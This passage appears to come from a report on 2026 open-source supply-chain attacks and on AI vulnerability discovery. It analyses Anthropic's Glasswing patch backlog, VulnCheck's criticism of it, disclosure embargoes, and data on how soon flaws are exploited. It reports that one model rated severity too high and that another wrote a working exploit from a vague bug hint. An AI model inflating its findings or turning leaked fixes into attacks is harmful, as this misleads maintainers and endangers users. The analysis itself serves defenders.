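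Attackers soon found another way to use a trusted release process. In September 2026, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported a hijacked npm package with valid provenance.

### Hijacks from July to October 2026

Other hijacks that year also used familiar methods. On 11 July attackers published a malicious version of the npm package jscrambler. SC Media's *Jscrambler npm package version 8.14.0 contained a malicious infostealer* (2026) reports that it ran as soon as someone installed it, despite recent changes to npm meant to prevent such attacks. The malware searched for cloud credentials and the configuration files of AI coding tools.

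In August a worm called ChainDrop spread through npm. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports more than 400 affected packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* cites a higher count from researchers at the security company Aikido. In October The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) reported that a version of the tensorlake package could steal credentials and use them to infect more packages.

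Databricks, a data and AI company, studied about 5,400 malicious npm packages published between December 2025 and October 2026. Only 7% were legitimate packages that attackers had compromised, but these accounted for more than 99% of the recorded download exposure, according to EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study*. Seven per cent is about 380 packages, fewer than either count for ChainDrop alone, so the study must have missed some packages or counted them differently. Compromised packages are downloaded more because a popular package already has users whose computers fetch each update automatically, whereas an attacker who creates a new package has to persuade people to install it.

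### What auditing could have caught

The four main cases began in different places, but outsiders played a large part in exposing at least three of them:

| Case | Entry point | Time live | Detection | What the attackers reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch nightly, December 2022 | A package name that was free on PyPI | Up to about five days | PyTorch learned of it on 30 December | Files and keys on users' Linux machines |
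| LiteLLM, March 2026 | A publishing token exposed through a security scanner | 2 hours 32 minutes | Crashing computers and user reports | Many companies' credentials, and Mercor |
| Axios, March 2026 | The lead maintainer's computer | 2 hours 54 minutes | Users, then another project member | A job that signed OpenAI's Mac applications |
| TanStack, May 2026 | A cache shared by two automated jobs | A few hours | Outside researchers | Two OpenAI devices and some internal repositories, and Mistral's packages |

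The false torchtriton was a separate package on PyPI, so reading PyTorch's source code would not have exposed it. But somebody who checked where each dependency came from could have noticed that the name was unclaimed on PyPI and registered it before the attacker did.

LiteLLM's public source code was clean too. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, describes the case as a mismatch between the source code and the published package. Comparing the two would have revealed an extra file and an altered one. LiteLLM's developers later compared every release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with its source code and found no mismatches.

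The best clue in the Axios attack was the new dependency, plain-crypto-js. The attackers had published an earlier version of that package only 18 hours before they added it to Axios, so a tool that examined new dependencies could have flagged it. The tool would have had to run automatically before each installation, because an engineer who reviewed updates once a day could easily have missed a version available for less than three hours.

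An audit could have prevented the TanStack attack only if it had covered the files that control the project's automated jobs as well as the libraries' code. Those files were public, and TanStack admitted that it had never audited its use of `pull_request_target`, although the danger was well known. PyPI recommends Zizmor, a free tool that looks for such mistakes. A lab could run Zizmor on the projects it depends on, but would then have to report any problems and wait for the maintainers to change their settings.

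## April to November 2026: what Anthropic found and what was fixed

Most of the malicious packages of 2026 were available for a few hours, but an ordinary flaw can stay in a program for years. The largest public record of what happens after AI finds such a flaw comes from Anthropic.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had not released the model publicly because it lacked strong enough safeguards against misuse. The organisations used it to search their own software for flaws, while Anthropic ran it on more than 1,000 open-source projects. Outsiders can follow only the open-source work. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and quietly patch flaws in their own products without affecting Anthropic's published figures.

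Early on, Anthropic found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used on billions of devices. According to Anthropic's May update, Mythos Preview wrote an attack that could forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity, so a criminal could have run a convincing copy of a bank's site. The wolfSSL developers have since fixed the flaw.

### From candidate to patch

Anthropic's dashboard shows running totals for each stage, from Claude's unchecked candidate flaws to finished patches. In the ordinary process, an outside security firm checks a finding and rates its severity before the maintainers receive a report. But Anthropic also sends maintainers many findings without this check, sometimes because the maintainers asked for them.

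The last stage is "patched upstream", which Anthropic defines in two slightly different ways. On the dashboard, it means that maintainers have created and released a fix. In the glossary, it means only that a patch "has landed", so the fix could be in the project's code but not yet in a release.

Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) gives the totals for 22 May, when Anthropic first published them. The table compares them with the dashboard of 2 November, 164 days later:

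| Stage | 22 May | 2 November | Average increase per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 27 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 | 26 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Acknowledged | 1,451 | 3,635 | 13 |
| Patched upstream | 97 | 629 | 3 |

Maintainers had patched 6% of the reported findings by May and 12% by November, but the number of reported findings without a known patch grew from 1,499 to 4,458 over the same period. At the average pace of those months, maintainers would need almost four years to clear that backlog, even if Anthropic sent them nothing more.

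The reports had gone to 281 projects by May and 680 by November. Help Net Security mistakenly gives 281 as the number of projects Anthropic scanned with its model.

Candidates surged towards the end of the period, which the daily averages don't show. In early October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) put the total at just over 29,000, so Claude produced almost 9,000 more over the next month or so. The outside firms had reviewed roughly 6,000 findings by early October, and only a few hundred more by 2 November. Models have become much better at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic says the success rate on CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

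Maintainers can go a long time without hearing about a confirmed flaw. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 of the reports sent to maintainers had gone through a firm. Some of the remaining 4,100 or so were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic says there are also many confirmed bugs that it and the firms have not had the capacity to report. These bugs have no deadline yet, because the deadline is counted from the date of the report.

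### Why there were so few patches

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were recent, and maintainers still had much of the 90-day disclosure period left. Some maintainers fix flaws without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic has to search for those fixes and probably misses some. Many maintainers were also overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

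Later figures show that the first reason, the age of the reports, can't explain most of the gap. All 1,596 reports sent by 22 May were at least 90 days old by 20 August. In early September the dashboard listed 421 patches in total. Even if every patch had been for a flaw reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only 26% of those flaws. With November's 629 patches, the maximum is 39% after more than five months. These limits would be somewhat higher if many of the reports were duplicates that Anthropic later stopped counting, but not enough to change the conclusion.

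Maintainers seem to patch serious flaws first. Anthropic estimated in May that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws, and that maintainers had patched 75 of them, or 14%. That leaves 22 patches for the other 1,066 reports, or 2%. The low overall share is less worrying if most of the unpatched flaws are minor, but 455 serious ones were still open at that point.

Anthropic also said that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include patched flaws, and 86% of the serious flaws were still open, so the true average was bound to be longer. The two-week figure mainly describes the maintainers who responded fastest.

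The share of reports that maintainers had acknowledged also fell, from 91% in May to 71% in November, which left 1,452 reports unanswered. Some of these were probably recent, and others may have gone to maintainers who saw no reason to spend time on a report that nobody had checked. The dashboard doesn't give separate patch rates for checked and unchecked reports, although 63% of the reports sent by November were unchecked.

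### VulnCheck's case against Glasswing

VulnCheck has followed the project since April and is its most persistent public critic. Its researcher Patrick Garrity set out the main complaints in two posts, one in September and one in November. VulnCheck's November post makes these claims:

- Anthropic had made only 7,349 of its 37,966 findings public, and its ledger marked just 217 as fixed.
- Since 8 September, Anthropic had added 11,813 findings but only 15 fixes.
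- The ledger marked about 1,650 findings as duplicates, more than seven times the number of fixes, and another 419 as withdrawn.
- The claimed true-positive rate had nevertheless risen from 90.8% to 94.2%.
- VulnCheck could attribute 442 CVE entries to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026, and knew of attackers exploiting only two of them.

Garrity's September post, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), added that Claude exaggerates how serious its findings are. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

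Garrity argues that Anthropic promised a great deal in April but that its own records show few fixes, though Garrity does not dispute that AI is good at finding vulnerabilities. Both companies have a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells access to its models and VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which it advertises at the end of its posts.

### Were 217 flaws fixed, or 629?

VulnCheck's 217 comes from Anthropic's disclosure ledger, a list of individual findings that accompanies the dashboard. Most entries show little more than a date, a severity rating and a hash, which is a kind of fingerprint calculated from the details of the finding. Nobody can work out the details from the hash. But once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that nothing has changed since Anthropic listed it. (A matching hash does not prove when Claude found the flaw, because the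 date on each entry comes from Anthropic's own records.)

A May message on Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, pointed out that "disclosed" on Anthropic's pages means reported to the maintainers, not made public. The ledger's 7,349 entries are therefore not all published flaws. Without the duplicates and withdrawn entries, the ledger has about 5,260, close to the 5,087 reported findings. The other 170 or so are probably findings that Anthropic had listed but not yet reported.

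The ledger lists 217 entries as "fixed", while the dashboard's 629 is the number of patches that Anthropic knows about. Cornelißen compared the two records and concluded that the 217 are part of the 629. In September, the ledger showed 202 fixes and the dashboard 421. VulnCheck's claim of 15 new fixes in two months is misleading because the dashboard's total rose by 208 in the same period.

VulnCheck's own list partly supports the higher number. It has 442 CVE entries credited to Anthropic, twice as many as the fixes in the ledger, and projects usually publish an entry once they have a fix. But VulnCheck looked for anything credited to Anthropic, so its list may include flaws from outside this programme.

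The gap is still Anthropic's responsibility, because the company had evidently fallen behind in publishing fixes. It generally kept the details of a flaw private for 45 days after a patch, which could explain why some patched findings did not yet appear as fixed. But 55 days passed between Garrity's September post and the November update, so all 421 of the earlier patches should have cleared the waiting period. The ledger still listed only 217 fixes. Until Anthropic catches up, outsiders have to take its word for about 400 of the 629 patches.

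This secrecy creates a practical problem for anyone who uses these projects. By November, maintainers had received 4,458 reports of flaws for which Anthropic knew of no patch. An engineer at another AI lab cannot look up which of the lab's dependencies are affected, because the ledger omits the project's name until the disclosure period ends. Anthropic has the full list and relies on many of the same projects. Publishing the names would help defenders but also show attackers where to search.

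### Duplicates and the 94.2% rate

Anthropic's glossary defines a "duplicate" as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck took the ledger's sudden jump from two duplicates to more than 1,600 as confirmation of its warning that other people would find and fix the flaws while Anthropic waited to report them, but duplicates in this sense don't count outsiders' discoveries. Anthropic marks an entry as withdrawn if somebody else had already reported the bug, but also if it retracted the finding or replaced the entry after editing its details, so the 419 withdrawals don't show how often outsiders reported a bug first. The 18 flaws patched before Anthropic reported them are better evidence for VulnCheck's warning, although the number is small.

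Cornelißen writes that Anthropic put the number of unchecked reports at nearly 5,000 in October. By November the dashboard showed 3,225, after Anthropic had removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings. If both figures are right, around a third of the unchecked reports were repeats or mistakes. Anthropic had already sent many of the duplicates to maintainers, so some had received two or more reports of the same bug. Each repeat or mistake took up a maintainer's time, and an outside firm might well have caught them.

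The 94.2% true-positive rate covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms reviewed, or 17% of all candidates. Anthropic prioritizes serious findings, so the firms did not see a random sample, and the rate for the other 31,590 could be quite different. The true positives also include bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix because they fall outside what the project is meant to protect against.

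In a small test before launching a new scanning service in October, Anthropic had penetration testers, who are paid to attack systems to find their weaknesses, assess 97 findings. They judged 85 to be genuine and new enough to report, 11 to be genuine but duplicates, and one to be invalid. The true-positive rate would be 99% if duplicates count as true positives, as they do on the dashboard, and 88% if they don't.

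VulnCheck used the curl reports as evidence against the 94.2% rate. Those reports came from the new service, which skips outside review, so they are weak evidence about a rate based on reviewed findings. They are a better guide to what a maintainer can expect from unreviewed findings.

### Does Claude exaggerate severity?

VulnCheck's comparison of severity ratings is sound, but the findings it covers are not typical. Claude rated 27% of the 23,019 candidates in May as high or critical, compared with 91.5% of the findings in VulnCheck's comparison. The second figure is much higher because Anthropic reports the most serious findings first, and because maintainers usually publish a rating only when they issue an advisory.

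The more useful question is how often experts agree when Claude does call a flaw serious. Anthropic's records give two very different answers:

| Comparison | Rated high or critical by Claude | Rating upheld by reviewers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reviewed findings, May | 1,752 | 1,094 | 62% |
| Reviewed findings on the ledger, November | 1,430 | 1,373 | 96% |

The November figure comes from a dashboard chart, which shows that Claude and the firms chose the same one of four severity levels 88% of the time. But the ledger contains only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. If a firm judged a flaw minor, Anthropic had less reason to report it soon, so many of the ratings that Claude set too high may never have reached the ledger. The May figure includes those ratings, along with findings that turned out not to be real.

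The maintainers' ratings fit the May figure better. If the flaws they considered serious were all among those that Claude considered serious, they agreed with Claude about 56% of the time. Together, these figures suggest that roughly two in five of Claude's high and critical ratings are too high or wrong. Anthropic points out that maintainers apply project-specific rules that Claude hasn't seen. That is a reasonable explanation, but maintainers may still put other work aside for an urgent report that turns out to be minor.

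### What two exploited flaws can tell us

VulnCheck takes the low number of exploited flaws as a sign that Glasswing's findings are not very useful to attackers. But one of the two was useful, because according to the dashboard it let anyone read the database of a website running Ghost, a publishing platform, without logging in.

The low number is weak evidence either way. Private reporting is meant to get flaws fixed before attackers know about them, so few flaws should be exploited if the programme succeeds. VulnCheck could also check only flaws with a published CVE entry, and many of Anthropic's findings don't have one. The dashboard lists 503 GitHub security advisories but only 230 CVE entries, and some findings have both. Attackers may start exploiting a flaw months after it is published, as many did with Log4Shell.

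### When the developers own the code

Anthropic's May update gives two examples of much faster repair. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Companies that scanned their own code with Claude Security patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

The second figure works out to about 100 patches a day, roughly 30 times the pace of the open-source projects that received Anthropic's reports. Those 680 projects had made fewer than one patch each on average, far below Mozilla's total. Firefox is also open source, so open-source code can be fixed quickly. Mozilla can do this because it employs developers who can change the code and release a new version without asking anyone.

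Both examples count only the flaws that developers fixed, so they do not show that ownership makes repair 30 times faster. Anthropic did not say how many Claude Security customers there were or how many flaws they left unfixed, so the share they fixed cannot be compared with the 12% for open-source projects. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by May, but Anthropic gave no total for how many they had fixed.

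A company can also deploy a fix to its own web application the same afternoon, while the maintainers of a popular library have to consider every program that depends on it and may have to backport the fix and write an advisory. Claude Security's users chose to run a scan, presumably when they had time to act on it, while many maintainers received reports they had not asked for. The customers' flaws may also have been easier to fix, since they were found with Claude Opus 4.7, which is not as good as Mythos Preview at finding sophisticated flaws.

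The examples support the more modest claim that a team with paid staff and control over its releases can deal with hundreds of AI findings in a few weeks. The slow pace elsewhere is therefore more likely due mainly to shortages of time and authority, as the maintainers say, than to the difficulty of fixing the flaws.

### The opt-in scanner

Anthropic responded to the shortage of reviewers by making review optional. On 8 October it launched OSS Scanner, the free service that curl joined later that month. Maintainers who sign up get Claude's reports by email as soon as a scan finishes, usually with instructions for reproducing each flaw and sometimes with a proposed patch. Later scans check for new flaws and any that earlier scans missed. Maintainers can tell the scanner which parts of the code to test and how their project rates severity. They can also pause the reports or leave the service.

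Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed. It says the service is for established, important projects whose maintainers can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws and want to find more. By that standard, many of the 680 projects on the dashboard would be poor candidates.

The assessment of 97 findings described above was the main evidence that the reports would be good enough. An early version of the scanner produced those findings from 48 projects (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*). An 88% pass rate is impressive for reports that no human had checked, but the test included only high- and critical-severity findings, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers. In curl's first batch, by contrast, the scanner rated 44 of the 45 claimed vulnerabilities as low severity and one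 as medium. The batch also included 23 ordinary bugs, as Stenberg reports.

Some maintainers are happy with this arrangement. Pogorelec quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, who said that AI reports had been "appalling" about 18 months earlier. He said Anthropic's reports, including the unedited ones, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He particularly valued reports with a working attack, because an engineer can confirm the flaw at once. OpenSSL has had paid developers since Heartbleed, so it is better placed than most projects to use such reports.

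The service removes one source of pressure, since unchecked findings have no fixed disclosure deadline. If Anthropic later confirms a finding through its ordinary process, the usual disclosure period may begin when it tells the maintainers. But a flaw without a deadline can stay unfixed indefinitely, and people who use the project have no way of knowing about it.

### GitHub and Microsoft's smaller experiment

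GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, tried sending far fewer reports. In a pilot called Codename MDASH, they reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the pilot. A Microsoft security model scanned the code, and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked by hand that each problem was real and worked out a fix before anyone contacted the maintainers. The checking took about two days per project. The six projects were AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty, which together have more than 20 billion downloads a month.

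By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws. An ImageMagick maintainer said that just reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour, and that the checked reports with suggested fixes were much quicker to handle. One of Netty's maintainers said that finding flaws was no longer the hard part, because fixing them depends entirely on how much time the maintainers have.

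Cornelißen reports an even higher share from KIberschutz, a small AI-assisted search for flaws that Cornelißen's own website runs. It also checks every finding before reporting it:

| Programme | Reports | Average per project | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, to 2 November | 5,087 | 7 | 12% |
| KIberschutz, to 11 November | 120 | 8 | 80% |
| GitHub and Microsoft, to 15 November | 99 | 17 | 56% |

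None of these programmes owned the code it examined, so outside maintainers can clearly fix a large share of the flaws that AI finds. The average number of reports per project cannot explain Anthropic's low share of fixes, since both other programmes sent more per project. Checking every report first and suggesting a working fix probably helped.

The comparison is not fair, though. The two smaller programmes covered only 21 projects together and reported their own results. GitHub and Microsoft chose their six from projects that had already received money from GitHub's security fund, and Microsoft announced a new version of its security model at the same time as the results. Anthropic sent reports to hundreds of projects, some of which probably had hardly any active maintainers. These projects were also receiving reports from other people using AI scanners.

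The share fixed also depends on whether unreleased fixes count. Only 14 of the pilot's 55 fixes had appeared in an official release by 15 November. Counting only those would reduce its share from 56% to 14%. That is barely above Anthropic's 12%, though the two are comparable only if Anthropic's figure also excludes unreleased fixes. Anyone who installed the latest releases of the six projects that day still got the other 41 flaws.

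## 2026: attacks between the public fix and the installed one

By 15 November, the maintainers in GitHub and Microsoft's pilot had written 41 fixes that were not yet in any official release. Most open-source projects develop in public, so anyone can usually read a fix as soon as a maintainer adds it to the code, and often earlier, during review. An attacker who compares the old code with the new can see what was wrong and attack people still running the old version, who have no official update to install until the release.

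Long before AI, attackers read public fixes to find flaws in software that had not yet been updated. In 2021, the company that posted the first Log4Shell screenshot may have found the flaw this way. The argument in 2026 is about how much less time and skill the work now takes.

### Ten minutes after a public fix

Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer science professor at Cambridge, helps maintain the compiler for the OCaml programming language. In August 2026 he was also helping to repair cohttp, an OCaml library for web servers. A flaw in cohttp could let a visitor read files outside the folder that a server shares. CIRCL's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026) dates the private report to 11 August, the public pull request with the fix to 14 August, and the fixed release to 20 August. The fix was therefore public for six days before anyone could install a release that included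 it.

*Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026) quotes Madhavapeddy, who wrote that within about ten minutes his own website was receiving requests that tried this kind of attack. He concluded that automated programs were watching public repositories.

He also tested whether an attacker needed to see the fix. According to tl;dr sec's *Bug Rumors → Exploits, Version Control DFIR, Agentic Worms*, Claude Fable refused to help, but the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a working attack in under a minute from a vague description of the flaw. He therefore "could have been exploiting it well before the public patch was available", according to a passage quoted in Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026).

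The test with DeepSeek is better evidence than the requests to Madhavapeddy's website. Automated scanners try this old and common type of attack on public websites all the time, so the timing of the requests could be a coincidence. Counting such requests on an ordinary day would help show whether it was. The test shows how much a hint helps. Someone who knows which library has a flaw, and roughly what kind, has little code left to search. But it was a single case, and Madhavapeddy knew that the hint was true. Real attackers would also have to check false rumours, although at a minute each that would be practical.

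Willison cites Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, as seeing the same problem. Craig-Wood describes a flood of reports, with more than 40 in a month after about 20 in ten years. That is a serious burden, but it isn't evidence that attackers are reading his fixes.

Madhavapeddy considers three remedies and finds a weakness in each. Maintainers can prepare a fix in one of GitHub's temporary private forks, but the project's automated tests don't run there. They could release fixes continuously, as Google does with Chrome, but unlike Chrome, a library may be inside a hundred products that its maintainers don't control. Large cloud providers can block an attack before it reaches their customers' servers, but an open-source project has no network where it could do this.

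### Can an embargo still hold?

Some embargoes failed in 2026 before users had an update. In May, Hyunwoo Kim reported a Linux kernel flaw called Dirty Frag to the kernel's security team. According to Jericho's *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (2026), outsiders worked out the flaw from the public fix, and the embargo broke five days early. Kim then published the details and a working attack. Jericho argues that a fully coordinated release is impossible for a Linux flaw because it affects too many vendors.

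An embargo on flaws in PHP, the language behind WordPress and Drupal, lasted much longer. Wiz reported the flaws on 24 August, PHP's security team acknowledged them four weeks later, and the patched versions came out on 21 October. Before the release, the CVE numbers leaked and working attacks began to circulate, according to Willison (2026). Even users who installed the update within an hour of its release would have been exposed to those attacks.

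Developers had been arguing about this since April, when the Linux developer Willy Tarreau wrote that "embargoes now play against security" because users stay exposed to anyone lucky enough to find the same problem. Allard replied in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that embargoes had always been a very poor idea.

Jeremy Stanley summarised the debate on Openwall. His summary included the objection that public AI services are slow and expensive, so saying that anyone could find a flaw with AI is like saying that anyone could find it with enough time and money. The objection is partly right about searching a whole program from scratch, but DeepSeek's minute of work suggests that it is wrong once an attacker has a hint. Stanley planned to keep advising colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes and, during an embargo, to be careful about using public AI services to write advisories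 or fixes.

Other maintainers would rather tell a smaller, more permanent group about flaws early. In May, Fallin and Schneidereit (2026) discussed a standing private list for Wasmtime, a program that runs other people's code in isolation. Organisations that use Wasmtime in production would get patches before the public. Fallin warned that such a list tends to grow. A longer list also makes leaks more likely. Schneidereit proposed making members justify their place periodically.

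Commercial services offer early fixes too. OpenUK, which promotes open technology in Britain, describes a shift towards clearing houses that share fixes with paying members first. None of the vendors publishes how long its fixes take to reach the public project, or how many ever do. An AI lab can afford to join, so it may gain while smaller users wait longer.

### Fixes that miss the version people run

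Many projects maintain several versions at once. New work goes into the main branch, the copy of the code that will become the next big release, while each older version has its own stable branch. *Understanding the Practice of Security Patch Management across Multiple Branches* (2022) describes how developers normally add security patches to these stable branches and publish fixed versions at regular intervals. If they forget to patch a stable branch, the fix is public but people using that supported version never get it.

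Roi Nisimi, principal security researcher at Orca Security, searched for such "backport gaps". He told Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, that he looks for a security fix in the main branch and checks whether the latest release has the same change. The most serious cases were also the easiest to spot because the maintainers, plainly aware that they were fixing a security flaw, had put a GitHub security advisory number in the fix's description.

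Nisimi blames missing or broken automation. Some projects have a label that is supposed to trigger copying a fix to other supported versions, but nobody applies it, or it doesn't work. Only the maintainers know which versions they still support, so somebody has to choose where each fix should go, and small teams often put new features first.

He told Bressers that he had scanned "the entire internet" and that the results were "in the thousands". That count is too vague to show what share of projects have the problem. A scan result is also not a confirmed vulnerability, because an old version may never have contained the faulty code, or its maintainers may have fixed it with a different change.

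In at least one clear case, the security company Calif found a flaw in QEMU, a program that runs virtual machines, and then learned that QEMU's developers had already fixed it. The fix was in version 11.0.0, released on 21 April 2026, but the developers had not backported it to any 10.x stable version. A lab that stayed on QEMU 10 and installed every update the same day would still have had the flaw. To get the fix, it would have needed to move to QEMU 11, a much bigger change than an ordinary security update.

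### Project Zero's early notices

Google Project Zero's 2025 policy of announcing reports early addresses a later delay, the time that companies shipping a product take to adopt an upstream fix. Willis argued that the notices would not help attackers, because they contain no technical details or anything else that would materially help someone find the flaw. The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* that he had mixed feelings about the change (Schneier, 2025).

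Madhavapeddy's test gives some reason to doubt Willis's argument. An attacker learns almost nothing from a notice that mentions only Windows, but a notice about FreeType, a library for drawing text, points to a program small enough for an AI agent to search thoroughly. Still, the notices omit the type of flaw, so they are a weaker hint than the one DeepSeek received.

It is hard to tell whether the policy works. On 3 November 2026, Project Zero listed 57 flaws reported that year and since fixed. The list has a column for the first date on which a user's device was known to have the fix, but the entry is "Unknown" for 46 of the flaws. For the other 11, the date was the same day as the fix, and the company that wrote the fix also shipped the product to users.

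The open-source projects on the list were often fast. Linux developers took between seven and 31 days to fix five flaws, and FreeType's developers fixed four within four days. Project Zero doesn't know when any of those nine fixes reached a device. (Google itself was slower in places, since five of the six overdue reports concerned its own Android system or Pixel phones.)

### How soon attackers strike

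The most detailed timing data for 2026 comes from VulnCheck, which keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, covers 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of the year. He measures from the day the CVE entry appeared to the earliest evidence of an attack. The median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80, which looks like a marked acceleration. The full counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) suggest a less dramatic change:

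| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| By the day of the CVE entry, or with no entry yet | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days later | 9% | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days later | 26% | 32% |
| More than a year later | 36% | 30% |

The first two rows made up about 38% of the flaws in 2025 and about 39% in 2026. The median dropped largely because flaws more than a year old made up a smaller share of the total. Garrity also counted roughly 200 newly published flaws that attackers had used within 31 days, about the same as in 2024 and 2025.

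Rapid7, another security company, measures the time from a flaw's publication to the day CISA adds it to the US government's list of exploited flaws. In Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026), the number of newly published flaws with confirmed attacks and a severity score of 7 or more rose from 71 to 146 in 2025. Relying on CISA's list misses a lot, because it is much shorter than VulnCheck's. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws on its list against its decoy machines, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. CISA may also add a flaw well after the first attack.

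Neither company counts from the day the fix becomes public. VulnCheck's *2026 State of Exploitation* (2026) uses the CVE date as a rough guide to when defenders learn of a flaw. For cohttp, OSV's *CVE-2026-82481* (2026) gives that date as 29 August, 15 days after the public fix and nine days after the release. If somebody had attacked a server in those two weeks, VulnCheck would have put the flaw in the first row, with flaws that attackers exploited before any maintainer knew of them. The gap between the public fix and the CVE date may be growing. Craig-Wood says that GitHub used to assign a CVE number in two or three days and now takes three to four weeks, so he publishes fixes marked "CVE-PENDING".

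According to tl;dr sec's summary, Madhavapeddy argues that the mean time to exploitation has become negative, meaning that attacks now come before the patch. VulnCheck's figures don't support this as a general rule. The first row shrank from 29% to 23%, when it should have grown if attackers were turning public fixes into attacks on a large scale and CVE entries were also arriving later. But the figures stop in June, two months before the cohttp case, and they include only attacks that somebody noticed and reported, which a small project's users may not be looking for.

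### What 1.4% of a doubled total means

VulnCheck had recorded 93,450 new CVE entries in 2026 by 9 November, nearly twice the 48,196 that Cisco Talos' *Patch, Track, Repeat* gives for all of 2025. At the year's average pace, 2026 would end with about 109,000, or 2.3 times the 2025 total. The share of CVEs exploited has fallen as the total has grown, and VulnCheck put it at 1.4% for the first half of 2026.

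The share was 2.7% in late 2023 and 1.9% in the first half of 2025, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). VulnCheck divides the number of flaws newly known to be exploited by the number of CVE entries published in the same period. The result isn't the chance that attackers will use a particular new flaw, because 148 of the 495 exploited flaws had been public for more than a year. VulnCheck (2026) found that attackers had used about 1% of the flaws published in 2025 by the end of that year.

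A constant share of a doubled total means twice as many exploited flaws:

1.4% × 48,196 ≈ 675

1.4% × 109,000 ≈ 1,526

The actual number of exploited flaws in 2025 was 884, or 1.8%. If 1.4% holds for the whole of 2026, the number will rise by almost three-quarters even though the share has fallen. For that to happen, attackers would have to start exploiting more than 1,000 flaws in the second half of the year, about twice as many as in the first.

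In the first half of 2026, the number of exploited flaws rose by 10% on the previous six months, while the number of CVE entries rose by 45%. Rapid7's *Nearly Two-Thirds of Vulnerabilities Exploited in Q2 2026 Required No User Interaction* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the second quarter. Disclosures of high and critical flaws doubled in a year to 8,539, while newly exploited flaws rose by up to 40%.

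Many of the flaws that AI tools find are minor or in programs that few people run, so attackers would gain little from exploiting them. Attackers can also still use plenty of older flaws. Of the 1,061 flaws that Garrity could attribute to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, which is about the same rate as for other flaws.

For a lab, the number of exploited flaws in its own software matters more than either percentage. A third of VulnCheck's 495 exploited flaws were in website management systems, mostly WordPress plugins, which a lab could largely ignore. Only 28 were in AI products, including LiteLLM, Ray and the model-tracking tool MLflow. A lab has to sort through twice as many entries to find the few that affect its software.

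### What updating within a day leaves open

A lab that installs every update within a day is faster than most. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that organisations are taking longer to repair flaws that attackers already use. For 379 of VulnCheck's 495 flaws (77%), the first evidence of attack came after the day the CVE entry appeared, and for 304 it came more than a month after. If a fix was available when the entry appeared, a lab that updates within a day would have been ahead of nearly all the known attacks on those 379 flaws. For the other 116, updating faster after the CVE entry would not have been enough.

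How much protection the one-day rule gives also depends on when the day begins. These are the delays for a hypothetical lab that used cohttp:

| What the lab waits for | Date available | Days from public fix to installation |
|---|---|---|
| The project's own release | 20 August | 7 |
| A CVE entry in its scanner | 29 August | 16 |
| A fixed Debian package | After 29 August | More than 16 |

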